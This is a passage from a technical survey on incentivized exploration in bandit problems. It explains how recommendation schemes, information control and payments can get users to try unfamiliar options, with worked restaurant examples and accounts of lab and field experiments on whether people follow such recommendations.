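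A simple tree of aggregators would not work with many levels, because each set of aggregators needs its own separate data and the number of groups at the bottom would multiply with every level added. The best design therefore interlaces the levels. Each level has σ² groups, labelled (u, v), with u and v running from 1 to σ. Group (u, v) sees the results of groups (v, 1) to (v, σ) in the level just below, and everything from the levels under that. Two groups with different values of v share the older data but see separate data from the level just below. That level is much larger than the older ones, so chance can still push the two groups towards different restaurants. Extra groups, whose results skip a level on the way up, handle gaps that are neither clearly large nor clearly small.

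A version with more levels also adapts to easy problems, with regret of order 1/Δ when the gap Δ is large. Every user sees a reasonable share of the earlier results.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants in the proofs are enormous. The three-level design uses 1,024 · log T sets of aggregators with about T^(6/7) users each. The middle level alone would need more than the total of T users unless T exceeds about 4 × 10²⁴. A designer could try much smaller numbers in simulations, but the proof would no longer cover them.

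Strong beliefs and large catalogues also lower the guaranteed probability that an arm is tried. The proof uses focus groups of (K − 1) · N_est + 1 members for K arms, and guarantees a trial of any given arm only when every member has a bad experience. With two arms, the guaranteed probability is 1/9 when N_est = 1 and 1/243 when N_est = 4. With five arms and N_est = 4, it is about one in 129 million.

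A numerical study that Immorlica and colleagues added in 2024 gives a more realistic picture of how much focus groups slow exploration with two arms. It compares how often the groups sample their less popular arm with how often an algorithm that assigns arms freely could do so. In the pairs of diners above, B gets 0.4 trials per pair instead of 1, so the platform needs 2.5 times as many people. The two-level design's regret bound grows with the cube root of this ratio, so it rises by only about 36%. When users' biases are as unfavourable as the model allows, the ratio in the study is acceptable for small N_est but rises quickly as N_est grows. The best groups are fairly small, and their exact size matters little. The study covers only the focus groups, so the case for the upper levels remains theoretical.

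### How low regret can persuade users

Showing users preselected reviews works without a known prior, but the platform must carefully arrange what information reaches each user. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* gives a scheme that also works without a known prior and uses plain recommendations. The scheme relies on users not knowing exactly how many people the platform has served before them.

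Take the original example, in which A's rate is 0.6 and B's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The platform sends the first 20 of 1,000 diners to B and everyone else to the better restaurant. If diners know their place in the queue, the first 20 refuse, and no recommendation can persuade them. Now suppose that each diner believes that every place from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. A diner hears "B" with probability 0.5 because B is good, and with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 because B is bad and the diner is among the first 20. B's expected advantage is therefore

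(0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 0.4) / 0.51 ≈ 0.19

and the diner follows the recommendation, even if it happens to be the very first one.

The same argument works for any algorithm with low swap regret. Let I_t be the recommendation in round t and μ_t(a) the mean reward of arm a in that round. Average swap regret is

r = (1/T) · max over φ of Σ_t E[ μ_t(φ(I_t)) − μ_t(I_t) ]

where φ is a rule that names a replacement for each arm, possibly the arm itself. A user who hears "a" and considers b instead doesn't know the round, τ, and treats all T rounds as equally likely. The expected gain from switching is

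E[ μ_τ(b) − μ_τ(a) | I_τ = a ] = (1/T) · Σ_t E[ (μ_t(b) − μ_t(a)) · 1{I_t = a} ] / P(I_τ = a)

The sum on the right, divided by T, is the average gain from the rule that replaces a with b and changes nothing else. Swap regret is the largest gain from any such rule, so the user gains at most r / P(I_τ = a) by switching. If r = 0.01 and the platform recommends arm a to one user in five, the gain is at most 0.05.

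In this setting, a regret guarantee also provides incentives, so the platform needs no separate incentive constraint and no knowledge of anyone's prior. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of rewards, including those a particular user considers likely, so it applies even if users disagree with one another or are all wrong.

Ordinary regret allows only one replacement arm for all recommendations, so good advice in some rounds can offset bad advice in others. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each recommended arm. If mean rewards never change, the same arm is the best replacement for every arm, so the two measures are equal. They stay close if mean rewards change slowly. In either case, a platform can use existing algorithms for ordinary regret, which are easier to obtain.

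### What users must believe

Dividing by P(I_τ = a) causes trouble if the platform hardly ever recommends a. The paper therefore assumes that users consider each arm a serious candidate. With probability at least α, the arm must beat every other arm by at least Δ, averaged over the places in the queue that the user considers possible. In those cases, an algorithm with average regret r can recommend other arms at most a fraction r/Δ of the time. With constant rewards, this limits the gain from switching to

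r / ( α · (1 − r/Δ) )

For r = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 if α is 0.1. If α is 0.01, the limit is 1.1, which rules nothing out because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is therefore weak for options that users think are unlikely to be the best, which are often the ones that need exploring.

Users must also believe that mean rewards change only slowly, and they must be unsure enough about their place. In the example, a diner who expects to be among the first L, with L at least 20, follows a recommendation of B only if

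0.5 × 0.2 ≥ 0.5 × (20/L) × 0.4

which requires L to be at least 40. More generally, the platform needs low regret over every stretch of the queue that some user might consider likely. An existing algorithm called Exp4.S keeps total regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds to about √(TK log(TK)). The average over L rounds becomes small once L is much larger than √T.

The paper illustrates this with customers who know their place to within about 500. That is the right order of magnitude for a million users if constants and logarithms are ignored, but they matter. With two arms, a million users and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on average regret falls to 0.05 only when L is about 108,000. A designer can tune the algorithm to shorter stretches, and a similar calculation for L = 10,000 gives about 0.045. But the algorithm may then keep exploring forever, so its regret over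 the full million rounds need not be sublinear.

Users can know the date and time without harming the scheme, because only their place in the queue matters. But displaying the number of reviews or a badge for early adopters reveals that place, which would undermine the scheme just when exploration is most needed.

The result is also only an approximate equilibrium. If everyone else follows, no user can gain much by deviating, but users who don't care about small differences might deviate anyway. Chakarov and colleagues give an example in which one option is worth 0 or 1 with equal chances and another is always worth about 1/2. If users settle for anything within a small ε of the best expected value, they may all choose the second option permanently. No message then gets anyone to try the first, even though it is the better option half the time.

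### Users who already know the history

The two approaches above still assume that the platform controls what users learn about past results, at least early on. Chakarov and colleagues drop this assumption. They return to the example in which A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and B's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. But now each diner has a 50% chance of privately knowing all earlier results, and the platform can't tell which diners know them.

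When A's quality is above 0.4, an informed diner will not go to B. A policy that everyone must be willing to obey can therefore never recommend B in those cases, because any diner might be informed. Nobody then tries B, so even if only a random half of diners are informed, the average loss is 0.072 per diner, the same as under full disclosure.

The platform can solve this problem by accepting some refusals. Chakarov and colleagues allow it to send any message, and assume only that users avoid options that are clearly worse given what they know. In this example, the messages can stay almost as simple as before. The platform sends diner 1 an empty message and then runs the usual three-step scheme. If a diner refuses a recommendation of B, the platform repeats that step with the next diner. It takes two attempts on average to reach an uninformed diner, so the platform soon learns about B, and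 the total loss no longer grows with the number of diners.

Uninformed diners must still be willing to go, and the possibility of earlier refusals makes this harder. Diner 3 hears "B" in three situations:

| What has happened | Contribution to B's expected advantage |
|---|---|
| Diner 2 tried B, and it was excellent | +0.16 |
| Diner 2 was informed and refused B | −0.04 |
| A's quality is above 0.8, and it is diner 3's turn to explore | −0.10 |

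The total is +0.02, down from +0.092 when nobody had outside information, so an uninformed diner 3 still goes to B. The total becomes negative if more than about 64% of diners are informed, and the platform would then have to explore more gradually. If everyone is informed, no message works, because every diner goes to A when A's quality exceeds 0.4.

When users are indifferent between options, the platform needs to send more than a recommendation. Suppose that A's quality is known to be 1/2 and B's is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Diner 1 may choose either, and the platform can't count on a recommendation to break the tie. It can instead give diner 2 a number. If diner 1 tried B, the number is B's quality. Otherwise, it is a random number above 1/2. A diner 2 who hears 0.7 knows that B either has quality 0.7 or is still untried, with an expected quality of 1/2. B is better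 than A in the first case and equally good in expectation in the second, so diner 2 chooses B. A number below 1/2 must be B's true quality, so diner 2 chooses A. Either way, the platform knows both qualities after two diners.

A platform that gives up all the classic assumptions at once can't expect to learn. In another example from the paper, users don't know which of two priors is correct. Option 1 is worth 0 under one prior and 0.5 under the other, and option 2 is the reverse. Option 3 is worth 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability under both. If users follow every recommendation that is defensible, the platform can find the best option. But always choosing option 3 is also defensible, since either of the other options might be worth 0. If users do that and option 3 is worth 0.25, they miss the option worth 0.5, and no message from the platform can change their choice.

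### Private tastes

A platform may also be ignorant of what its users like. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* has a simple example of why this matters for learning. Half of all diners like spicy food and half don't, and there are two possible worlds:

| | Spice lovers | Other diners |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A is worth 3, B is worth 4 | A is worth 2, B is worth 0 |
| World 2 | A is worth 2, B is worth 0 | A is worth 3, B is worth 4 |

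Both worlds are equally likely, so everybody expects 2.5 at A and 2 at B, and the first diner goes to A. If the platform knows that diner's taste, the rating reveals which world is true. The platform can then send the half of its users who would prefer B there, which raises the average from 2.5 to 3. If it sees only the ratings, threes and twos are equally likely in both worlds, so it learns nothing and nobody ever goes to B.

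A platform that doesn't know a user's taste can send a menu, such as "B if you like spicy food, A otherwise", and ask about tastes in a survey afterwards, when users have no reason to lie. The paper proves that with these reports, the platform can eventually do as well as if it had known everyone's taste from the start, though exploration takes much longer.

If the platform learns users' types, adding a new type can therefore only expand the set of options that it can get each type to try. Otherwise, a new type can shrink that set, because it makes the ratings harder to interpret.

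### Clinical trials and products that people discuss

Controlling what people know is much more realistic in clinical trials than in consumer markets. Regulations and professional practice require researchers to fix a trial's design in advance and explain it to patients. Researchers also withhold interim results and try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials*, use these conditions to address the difficulty of recruiting patients.

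A patient in a trial chooses only whether to join, not which treatment to receive. The incentive condition is therefore that joining must look at least as good to the patient as the best alternative outside the trial. Researchers also have a different aim. They want accurate estimates for every treatment, and ideally they would assign treatments with equal probabilities throughout.

Suppose that an established treatment works in 60% of patients and is available outside the trial. A new one works in either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. A trial that assigns each with probability 1/2 offers an expected success rate of 55%, so patients stay away. Li and Slivkins start with a warm-up stage of fixed length, for example with paid volunteers. The main stage then favours the treatment that did better. If the warm-up identifies the better treatment, that treatment has an expected success rate of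 70%, and the other has 40%. Patients will join if the probability q of getting the worse treatment satisfies

(1 − q) × 0.7 + q × 0.4 ≥ 0.6

so q can be as high as 1/3. Compared with an even split, the trial needs 1.5 times as many patients to get the same number on the worse treatment. It also can't use the warm-up data in its final estimates. Li and Slivkins prove that designs of this kind have nearly the smallest worst-case error that any design can achieve while patients are willing to join. The scheme concerns only the decision to join. A patient who has seen how the treatment is working may still leave.

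A restaurant guide can't control what diners learn elsewhere. They talk to friends, read other sites and post photographs, and the platform doesn't know who has seen what. Even a platform that withholds its own data has to plan for some informed users. If a product is popular and widely discussed, nearly all its users may be informed.

### Matching the scheme to the designer's knowledge

| What the designer knows or controls | Suitable scheme | Main cost or limit |
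|---|---|---|
| Users' shared prior, and everything they hear about past results | Recommendations that satisfy the BIC condition | Users may refuse if the assumed prior is wrong |
| Who sees which results, but not users' exact beliefs | Focus groups, with aggregators if simulations support them | Early users know little; strong beliefs and many options make it expensive |
| That users are unsure of their place over a long stretch of the queue | An algorithm with low regret on every such stretch | Incentives are approximate, and weak for options that users consider long shots |
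| That some users know past results, but not which ones | Ordinary recommendations, repeated after refusals | Slower as more users are informed |
| That users' tastes differ, and that users will report them afterwards | Menus followed by a survey | Much longer exploration |
| Treatment assignment and all interim results, as in a clinical trial | A warm-up stage, then unequal randomization | More patients for the same accuracy |
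| That almost everyone knows past results | Payments, or trials by the platform's own staff | Messages alone can't get users to try an option that looks worse |

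## Paying users to try unfamiliar options

A platform that pays users to explore can show everyone the full record of past results. A discount or reward makes up the difference in apparent value between the option that looks best and the one the platform wants tested. Payment therefore works even when no recommendation could persuade users to explore. One such case is the original restaurant example, where diners know that A's rate is 0.6 and think B's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2.

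B's expected rate is 0.5, so the first diner will go there for a payment worth 0.1 of a good meal. If that meal is good, B's expected rate rises to 0.68 and the next diner goes without payment. If it is bad, the rate falls to 0.32 and the next diner must be paid the equivalent of 0.28 of a good meal. Suppose the platform pays whenever necessary and gives up on B once bad meals there outnumber good ones by three. Its total payments then average about 0.7 of a good meal, and it abandons a good B in one case in 64. With 1,000 diners, the expected gain is about 97 good meals.

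### The trade-off between payments and lost reward

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, worked out what a platform can guarantee with a given budget. In their model, myopic users arrive one at a time, and everyone knows the prior and all past results. Each user picks the arm with the highest sum of expected reward and payment. To move a user from the best-looking arm to arm i, the platform has to pay

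c = max_j E[μ_j | history] − E[μ_i | history]

Rewards and payments in round t count with weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a process that ends after each round with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to ten users on average. Let OPT be the expected discounted reward of a platform that could assign users to arms directly. A pair (ρ, b) is achievable if, on every bandit problem of this kind, the platform can secure a reward of at least ρ · OPT while paying at most b · OPT in expectation. The pair is achievable if

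√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

and not achievable if the left side is smaller than the right. On the boundary, the lost share of reward is therefore (√γ − √b)². With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 10% of OPT, this is (0.949 − 0.316)² = 0.4, so the platform can guarantee 60% of OPT. Other budgets give:

| Budget, as a share of OPT | Guaranteed reward, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 60% |
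| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

The first payments buy the most. A longer horizon hardly changes the picture: as γ approaches 1, a 10% budget still guarantees about 53%.

A simple policy achieves this. In each round, the platform lets the user choose freely with probability p, and otherwise pays them to choose the arm that an optimal algorithm would pick. Let x be the expected reward of the best-looking arm and y that of the algorithm's arm. The average reward per round is then y + p(x − y) and the average payment is (1 − p)(x − y), so the extra reward from free choices helps to offset the payments. The drawback is that the optimal algorithm advances only in the paid rounds, so its discoveries come later and count for less.

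Frazier and colleagues call the worst cases "diamonds in the rough". Suppose a familiar restaurant is worth 1 per visit, and there is an endless supply of new ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 250,000 per visit and otherwise worthless. A new restaurant is worth 0.25 in expectation to its first visitor, so that visitor needs a payment of 0.75 to try it. But each trial is worth 2.5 in total, because a successful find would serve ten users on average. With γ = 0.9, letting users choose freely yields 10, and assigning them directly yields 25. If the platform pays one user in three, it gets 15 and spends 2.5. These are 60% and 10% of 25, exactly as the formula gives.

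Few catalogues look like this. In the two-restaurant example, payments came to about 0.1% of the total reward. Because the formula describes what a budget can guarantee on every problem, it may greatly overstate the budget that a particular platform needs.

Users may also differ in how much they value money. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives the example of a professional photographer, who is less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera at a discount. If one unit of money is worth r units of reward to a user, the platform has to pay (x − y)/r. When it can observe r, the cheapest policy pays only users whose r is above a cutoff. Han and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can get users to choose the optimal arms if the platform sees only the reward and not which arm a user chose.

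### How the bill grows with the number of users

Without a known prior, users can only compare the arms' average rewards so far. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, show that in this setting any algorithm with low regret on all problems must make total payments that grow at least as fast as log T on some of them. The payment in a single round can differ from the regret. If the better of two arms has averaged 0.1 so far and the worse one 0.9, the platform must pay 0.8 for a trial of the better arm, which adds no regret, and nothing for a trial of the worse arm, which does add regret.

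UCB1 keeps payments close to this minimum. It picks an arm with a lower average only if the arm's confidence radius makes up the difference, so the payment never exceeds that radius, which shrinks with every trial of the arm. For a million diners and two arms with a gap of 0.2, Wang and Huang's bound on total payments is equivalent to about 1,120 good meals, compared with the 200,000 good meals the diners would lose if they never tried the better arm.

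Differences in taste can stop total payments from growing at all. In the earlier example, diners have a taste for spice x between −1 and 1, A is worth 0.6 to everyone, and early reviews have lowered the estimate for B to 0.2 + 0.3x. Nobody goes to B without payment, but a standing offer of 0.13 attracts diners with x above 0.9, or one in twenty if tastes are evenly spread. The others refuse, so the platform pays them nothing. If everyone had a taste of zero, each trial would cost 0.4. Once the estimate has recovered towards the true 0.5 + 0.3x, a third of all diners go to B without payment.

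Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, prove a general result of this kind. Each arm has several attributes, and users weight them according to private tastes. The platform knows only how tastes are distributed. It offers payment for an arm only if the arm has had few trials and the next user would be unlikely to choose it without payment. If each of N arms is the favourite of at least a share p of users, total payments are at most of order N² · e^(2/p), however many users arrive. The factor e^(2/p) is about 55 when p is one half and about 485 million when p is one tenth. If the platform knows p, or if there are only finitely many types of taste, the bound is instead polynomial in N and 1/p. With finitely many types, regret also stops growing with T.

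*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) uses payments to create variety among the contexts when users don't supply enough. It is an open problem how little a platform could pay and still get a reasonable regret guarantee in that setting.

### Payments that change the feedback

These results assume that a paid user reports the same experience as an unpaid one. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites studies of customer satisfaction in which people gave higher ratings after a discount or coupon. Its model adds a drift to the reported reward. The drift is zero without payment, never falls as the payment rises, and grows by at most l units per extra unit of money.

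The danger depends on how the platform sets the payment. Suppose restaurant A's true rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, and each unit of money adds one unit to the rating. With a fixed coupon worth 0.15, B's average settles at 0.65, above A's. Diners keep going to B after the coupon ends, and after 1,000 paid reviews it takes 500 unpaid ones to bring B's average back down to 0.6. If the platform instead pays only the current gap between the averages, the payment shrinks as B's rating rises. B's average then settles at 0.55, apart from random variation, and A stays ahead.

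Liu and colleagues prove that regret and total payments still grow only as log T when payments cover the current gap. With UCB1, the payment is at most the confidence radius, so the average drift shrinks as trials accumulate, but the regret bound still grows by a factor of about (l + 1)². In simulations with nine arms and 20,000 rounds, raising l from 0 to 1.1 increased UCB's regret from about 350 to more than 800 and Thompson sampling's from 25 to 75. Thompson sampling's payments totaled only 25, compared with 423 for UCB. Greedy choice without payments had a regret of nearly 6,000.

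*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege et al., 2025) extends the model to infinitely many arms, where similar arms have similar rewards. The platform picks a grid of representative arms and runs UCB on it. Regret and total payments are both at most of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe an arm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on payments for a million users is about 32,000 with two dimensions and 139,000 with five. Paying users to explore a large catalogue is therefore affordable only if a few features capture most of what determines an item's reward.

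All these schemes also require the platform to know how users respond to money. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems* (2025) finds that regret can be linear without this knowledge, but falls to about √T if the platform knows which arm each type of user would choose under any incentive. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff (2024) study users whose responses to an offer are harder to predict because they are still learning about the arms and sometimes explore unprompted.

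### Who takes the discount

Even if every rating is honest, a discount can distort the average by changing who supplies the ratings. Suppose that 30% of diners are students, who enjoy 70% of their meals at B, and that other diners enjoy 40%. The average across all diners is then 49%. If 80% of students but only 20% of other diners take up a discount, students write 63% of the reviews and the average in the reviews is 59%. More reviews would make this figure more precise but no closer to 49%.

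If the platform knows which reviewers are students, it can correct the average by weighting students and other diners according to their share of all diners, but it can't correct for traits it doesn't observe. Paying only those who value money most saves on payments but makes the bias worse whenever those people also have different tastes. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that users' results reveal an arm's attributes, such as how spicy the food is, rather than how much a particular diner liked it. Recommendations avoid it because the platform picks the explorers at random and, in theory, they all comply.

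### Payment compared with information control

The payment needed to get a user to try an unfamiliar option depends on the gap between expected rewards, but not on how firmly the user holds those beliefs. The number of users a recommendation scheme needs depends on both. In the earlier example, where users had strong beliefs about both restaurants, recommendations needed at least 2,058 users to guarantee that someone tried B. A payment worth a third of a good meal is enough to get the first diner to go.

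Payment is also more open, because users see what the platform knows and don't have to work out what a recommendation implies or trust a hidden rule. But if payments inflate ratings, the public record misleads later users. The platform could leave paid reviews out of the public average, but it would then be withholding information again. Labelling those reviews keeps the record complete and lets readers judge them.

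Paid explorers are better treated on average because the payment covers their expected loss, but it doesn't insure them against a bad outcome. If B is bad, the first diner in the opening example loses 0.4 of a good meal in expectation and receives only 0.1, which leaves the diner 0.3 worse off. That hardly matters for a meal, but a medical treatment or an unsafe product may cause harm that no later payment can compensate for. Han and colleagues note that people with less money usually value a payment more, so the cheapest policy also tends to concentrate the risk on poorer users.

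Some drawbacks of exploration have little to do with the quality of a single option. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that the benefits of more novelty often level off or reverse, and that this tends to happen earlier for users with short histories. A discount may persuade a new user to try another unfamiliar item without making the service less tiring to use. Recommendation schemes have the same problem, so limiting how much each user explores makes sense under either approach.

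### Paying only for the first samples

A platform can combine the two approaches by paying for a warm start and then relying on recommendations. In the opening example, one visit to B is enough to make Thompson sampling's recommendations worth following. If the platform keeps the result private, it pays 0.1 of a good meal once, compared with an average of 0.7 under full disclosure. Sellke points out that the total payment in such a scheme doesn't grow with T, whereas earlier schemes for linear contexts needed payments of about √T, under somewhat different assumptions.

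The budget can be smaller still if the platform has enough users. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) describes a scheme that combines recommendations with payments and comes close to the optimum on any positive budget, though smaller budgets require more users.

The money could also come from the suppliers. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* proposes charging each restaurant a fee to join. When the number of warm-start samples per restaurant grows only as log K, the fee does too. If 20 samples per restaurant are enough in a guide to 100 restaurants, about 40 should be enough in a guide to 10,000.

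The fee has to cover the payment per sample times the number of samples. For the same number of samples, a restaurant that diners expect to be 0.3 worse than the favourite would therefore pay three times as much as one they expect to be 0.1 worse. Good newcomers that make a poor first impression would pay the most, and those without the cash might not join at all. A platform could lend them the fee. It could also charge every restaurant the same amount, but then the more promising newcomers would subsidize the rest. Any fee also affects which creators join and how they behave, which the standard bandit model leaves out.

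## Testing whether people follow such recommendations

A BIC policy makes it worthwhile for users to follow recommendations, but they may not realize this. In the scheme that recommends B to diner 2 whenever A's quality is at most 0.8, diner 2 has to work out that hearing "B" lowers A's expected quality from 0.5 to 0.4. One diner's mistake also affects the next, because recommendations to diner 3 are worth following only if diner 2 has probably tried B.

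No published experiment seems to have tested such a scheme on people. In experiments on related problems, people respond to recommendations, but less reliably than the theory requires.

### Private recommendations in a group

In *For the ‘Greater Good’*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) recruited 2,600 people online and put them in groups of four. Each person chose between options A and B, and each option had room for two people. If more than two wanted the same option, a random order decided who got it. A gave 300 points. In one scenario, B gave 100, 300 or 500 points with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, drawn separately for each person. In a less favourable scenario, it gave 0, 200 or 400 with the same probabilities.

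Some participants knew only these odds, while others knew exactly what B would pay them. The rest got a private recommendation from a computer programmed with everyone's payoffs to maximize the group's total. It recommended B to the two people with the highest payoffs from B, so a recommendation of B raises B's expected payoff by about 74 points and a recommendation of A lowers it by the same amount. A self-interested person should therefore always follow the recommendation in the favourable scenario and always choose A in the less favourable one.

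| Scenario | Recommendation | B's expected payoff (A pays 300) | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | None | 300 | 34% |
| Favourable | A | 226 | 20% |
| Favourable | B | 374 | 69% |
| Less favourable | None | 200 | 14% |
| Less favourable | A | 126 | 5% |
| Less favourable | B | 274 | 38% |

Overall, people followed about 71.5% of recommendations. In the favourable scenario, 31% of those who were recommended B refused it and lost an average of 74 points by doing so. In the less favourable one, 38% accepted B and lost an average of 26 points.

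Compliance rates can mislead without a baseline. In the less favourable scenario, 95% of people followed a recommendation to choose A, but 86% chose A without a recommendation. Recommending B increased the share choosing it by 35 percentage points in the favourable scenario and by 24 in the other. People therefore responded even when they should have ignored the recommendation.

In theory, recommendations should have beaten full information in the favourable scenario and given groups the maximum total of about 1,350 points. Groups actually earned 1,262 points with recommendations, 1,278 with full information and 1,195 with neither. The first two totals do not differ statistically significantly. In the less favourable scenario, full information was clearly better than recommendations, with 1,077 points against 1,031. Recommendations did not significantly improve on the 1,010 points groups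 earned with no information.

Dasgupta and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to misunderstanding. About 63% of participants failed at least one comprehension question. Among people who received recommendations in the less favourable scenario, 77% of those who had failed a question made the self-interested choice, compared with 85% of those who had not. When participants explained their choices, about half ignored the recommendation or didn't mention it, and fewer than 1% mentioned helping others. So most of those who accepted B against their own interest were probably confused rather than trying to help others.

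This experiment tested whether people draw the right conclusion from a private recommendation that serves a group. It did not involve learning over time, because the computer had all the payoffs from the start and nobody's choice produced information for anyone else. The reward for following a recommendation was also much larger than in an optimal exploration scheme, which leaves diner 2 almost indifferent, so compliance with such a scheme could well be lower.

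### What partial compliance would do to the restaurant scheme

Suppose that diners always follow recommendations of A, but follow recommendations of B only with probability c and otherwise go to A. If a diner refuses to explore, the platform tries again with the next one. For diner 3, B's expected advantage is then

0.192c − 0.1

The first term is the gain if diner 2 has tried B and found it excellent. The second is the loss if A's quality is above 0.8 and diner 3 has to explore. Repeating a refused recommendation adds nothing to the sum, because A and B are equally good on average in those cases. The sum is positive only if c is at least 52%. At the 68.5% rate from the favourable scenario, the sum is about 0.03, compared with 0.092 under full compliance.

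Refusals also reduce what later diners gain. B is excellent with probability 0.4, and when it is, each diner who goes there gains an average of 0.5 over going to A. The long-run average quality is therefore 0.5 + 0.2c, where c is the compliance rate. At 68.5% compliance this is 0.637, barely above the 0.628 that perfectly rational diners would get under full disclosure, and below 64% compliance it is lower than under full disclosure.

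Most of the loss comes from diners who ignore good advice after exploration has ended. The platform can avoid this loss by publishing the full record, starting on a date fixed in advance. If it published as soon as someone had tried B, diners who saw no record would know that a recommendation of B was an experiment.

### Private and public messages

Making recommendations private may also make people less likely to follow them. In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) compared private with public messages in a laboratory. Theory predicts that private messages persuade better when actions are strategic substitutes, which become less attractive as more people take them. In the experiment, public messages worked just as well for substitutes and, as predicted, better for strategic complements, which become more attractive as more people take them. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, one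 reason was that participants disliked complexity and being treated differently from others.

Ziegler studied how to coordinate an audience rather than how to learn about options, but the result casts some doubt on the advantage of private recommendations over public ratings in Che and Hörner's model of new products. A platform could test a public message alongside a private one before accepting the extra complexity of private messages.

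### Advice to explore

*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people accept advice that is openly exploratory. The 587 online participants played bandit tasks of 70 choices each, with ten boxes of unknown average value, and earned a bonus based on their points. After three tasks on their own, most participants got a recommendation before every choice in three more tasks, while a control group continued without advice.

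Like UCB1, the algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty to each box's estimated mean and recommended the box with the highest total. The bonus was the estimate's uncertainty multiplied by 0.4 in the exploitative version, 1.4 in the balanced one and 3.3 in the explorative one. In simulations without people, the exploitative and explorative versions earned the same average reward, so higher rewards could not explain a preference for one over the other.

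| Advice | Choices matching the advice, out of 70 | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.9 |
| Exploitative | 57 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 54 | 60.8 |
| Explorative | 35 | 60.0 |

An exploitative algorithm often recommends the box that a person would have chosen anyway, so part of the difference in matches arises without any distrust. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues modelled each participant's tendency to explore, and still found that people were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they themselves did. People may take consistent advice as a sign of expertise and frequent changes as a sign of ignorance. The improvement over no advice was statistically significant for the exploitative and balanced versions but not for the explorative one.

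The published version, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), warns that advice can even make behaviour less varied if people ignore its exploratory parts.

These participants explored for their own later benefit, so a conflict of interest can't explain their reluctance. Users whose trials benefit only strangers would have even less reason to comply. However, the participants could notice the changes because they saw dozens of recommendations in a row, while a diner who gets a single recommendation has nothing to compare it with. The finding therefore matters most for platforms with frequent users. These platforms may do better to hide a few trials among otherwise stable recommendations than to change their advice constantly.

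The source of advice may matter too. In a laboratory experiment by Schotter and co-authors, subjects were more willing to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy the predecessor's action, although in equilibrium both carry the same information. A platform might therefore get more people to follow recommendations by passing on earlier users' own advice, but it would have to accept whatever those users recommended.

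### Exploring when others share the benefit

The case for incentives assumes that people explore less when they can learn from others. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested this with 100 subjects and no recommender. In groups of two or three, subjects switched freely between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that was equally likely to be good or bad. A bad option never paid out, so the longer a risky option was tried without success, the less likely it was to be good. In some groups, everyone's risky option had the same quality and members saw one another's results. In control groups, the quality of each member's risky option was independent of the others'.

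Someone who cares only about the present payoff should stop choosing the risky option once the probability that it is good falls below 40%. Someone who explores for their own future benefit should keep choosing it down to 23%, and a pair that maximizes its joint payoff should keep choosing it down to 10%.

Members of pairs with a shared risky option spent 59% of their time on it before the first success, compared with 82% in control pairs. Some of this difference is efficient, because two people's failures lower the probability faster than one person's. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore also compared the two kinds of pair at the same probability. When it was between 23% and 34%, where theory predicts free-riding, the figures were 51% and 78%. The results for groups of three were almost the same.

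Calculated free-riding accounted for only part of this. Subjects with a shared option also used the risky option less when it was clearly in their own interest, choosing it 68% of the time in pairs, compared with 90% in the control groups. A further comparison found evidence of strategic behaviour in pairs but not in groups of three.

The control groups also show that people are not always myopic. At probabilities between 23% and 34%, the safe option has the higher immediate payoff, yet these subjects chose the risky one 78% of the time. They were making many choices in a row, so they could use what they learned. The result supports treating frequent users differently from people who choose only once, but it is not evidence that one-time users would explore voluntarily.

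Nakawake and Kobayashi (2024), in *Exploring new technologies for the future generation*, studied people whose exploration could help a successor. In each of 50 trials, participants could redesign a virtual arrowhead or hunt with their current design to earn points. Their final design went to another participant. They explored more than people who had no successor only if they received a bonus proportional to the successor's score.

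The experiment had 20 first-generation participants in each condition, so it could have missed a small altruistic effect. Its results give a platform little reason to rely on goodwill, but they suggest paying early users according to how much later users benefit from their trials. This would reward informative trials rather than every purchase of an unfamiliar product.

### Evidence from a film site

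A real platform offers users many more options than two restaurants and makes more than one recommendation. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month field experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site's algorithm ranked highest and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group, and surveys asked users what they expected of films from it. For the second, exposure-only group, the surveys asked the same question, but the site did not recommend the films. The site neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group, which served as the control.

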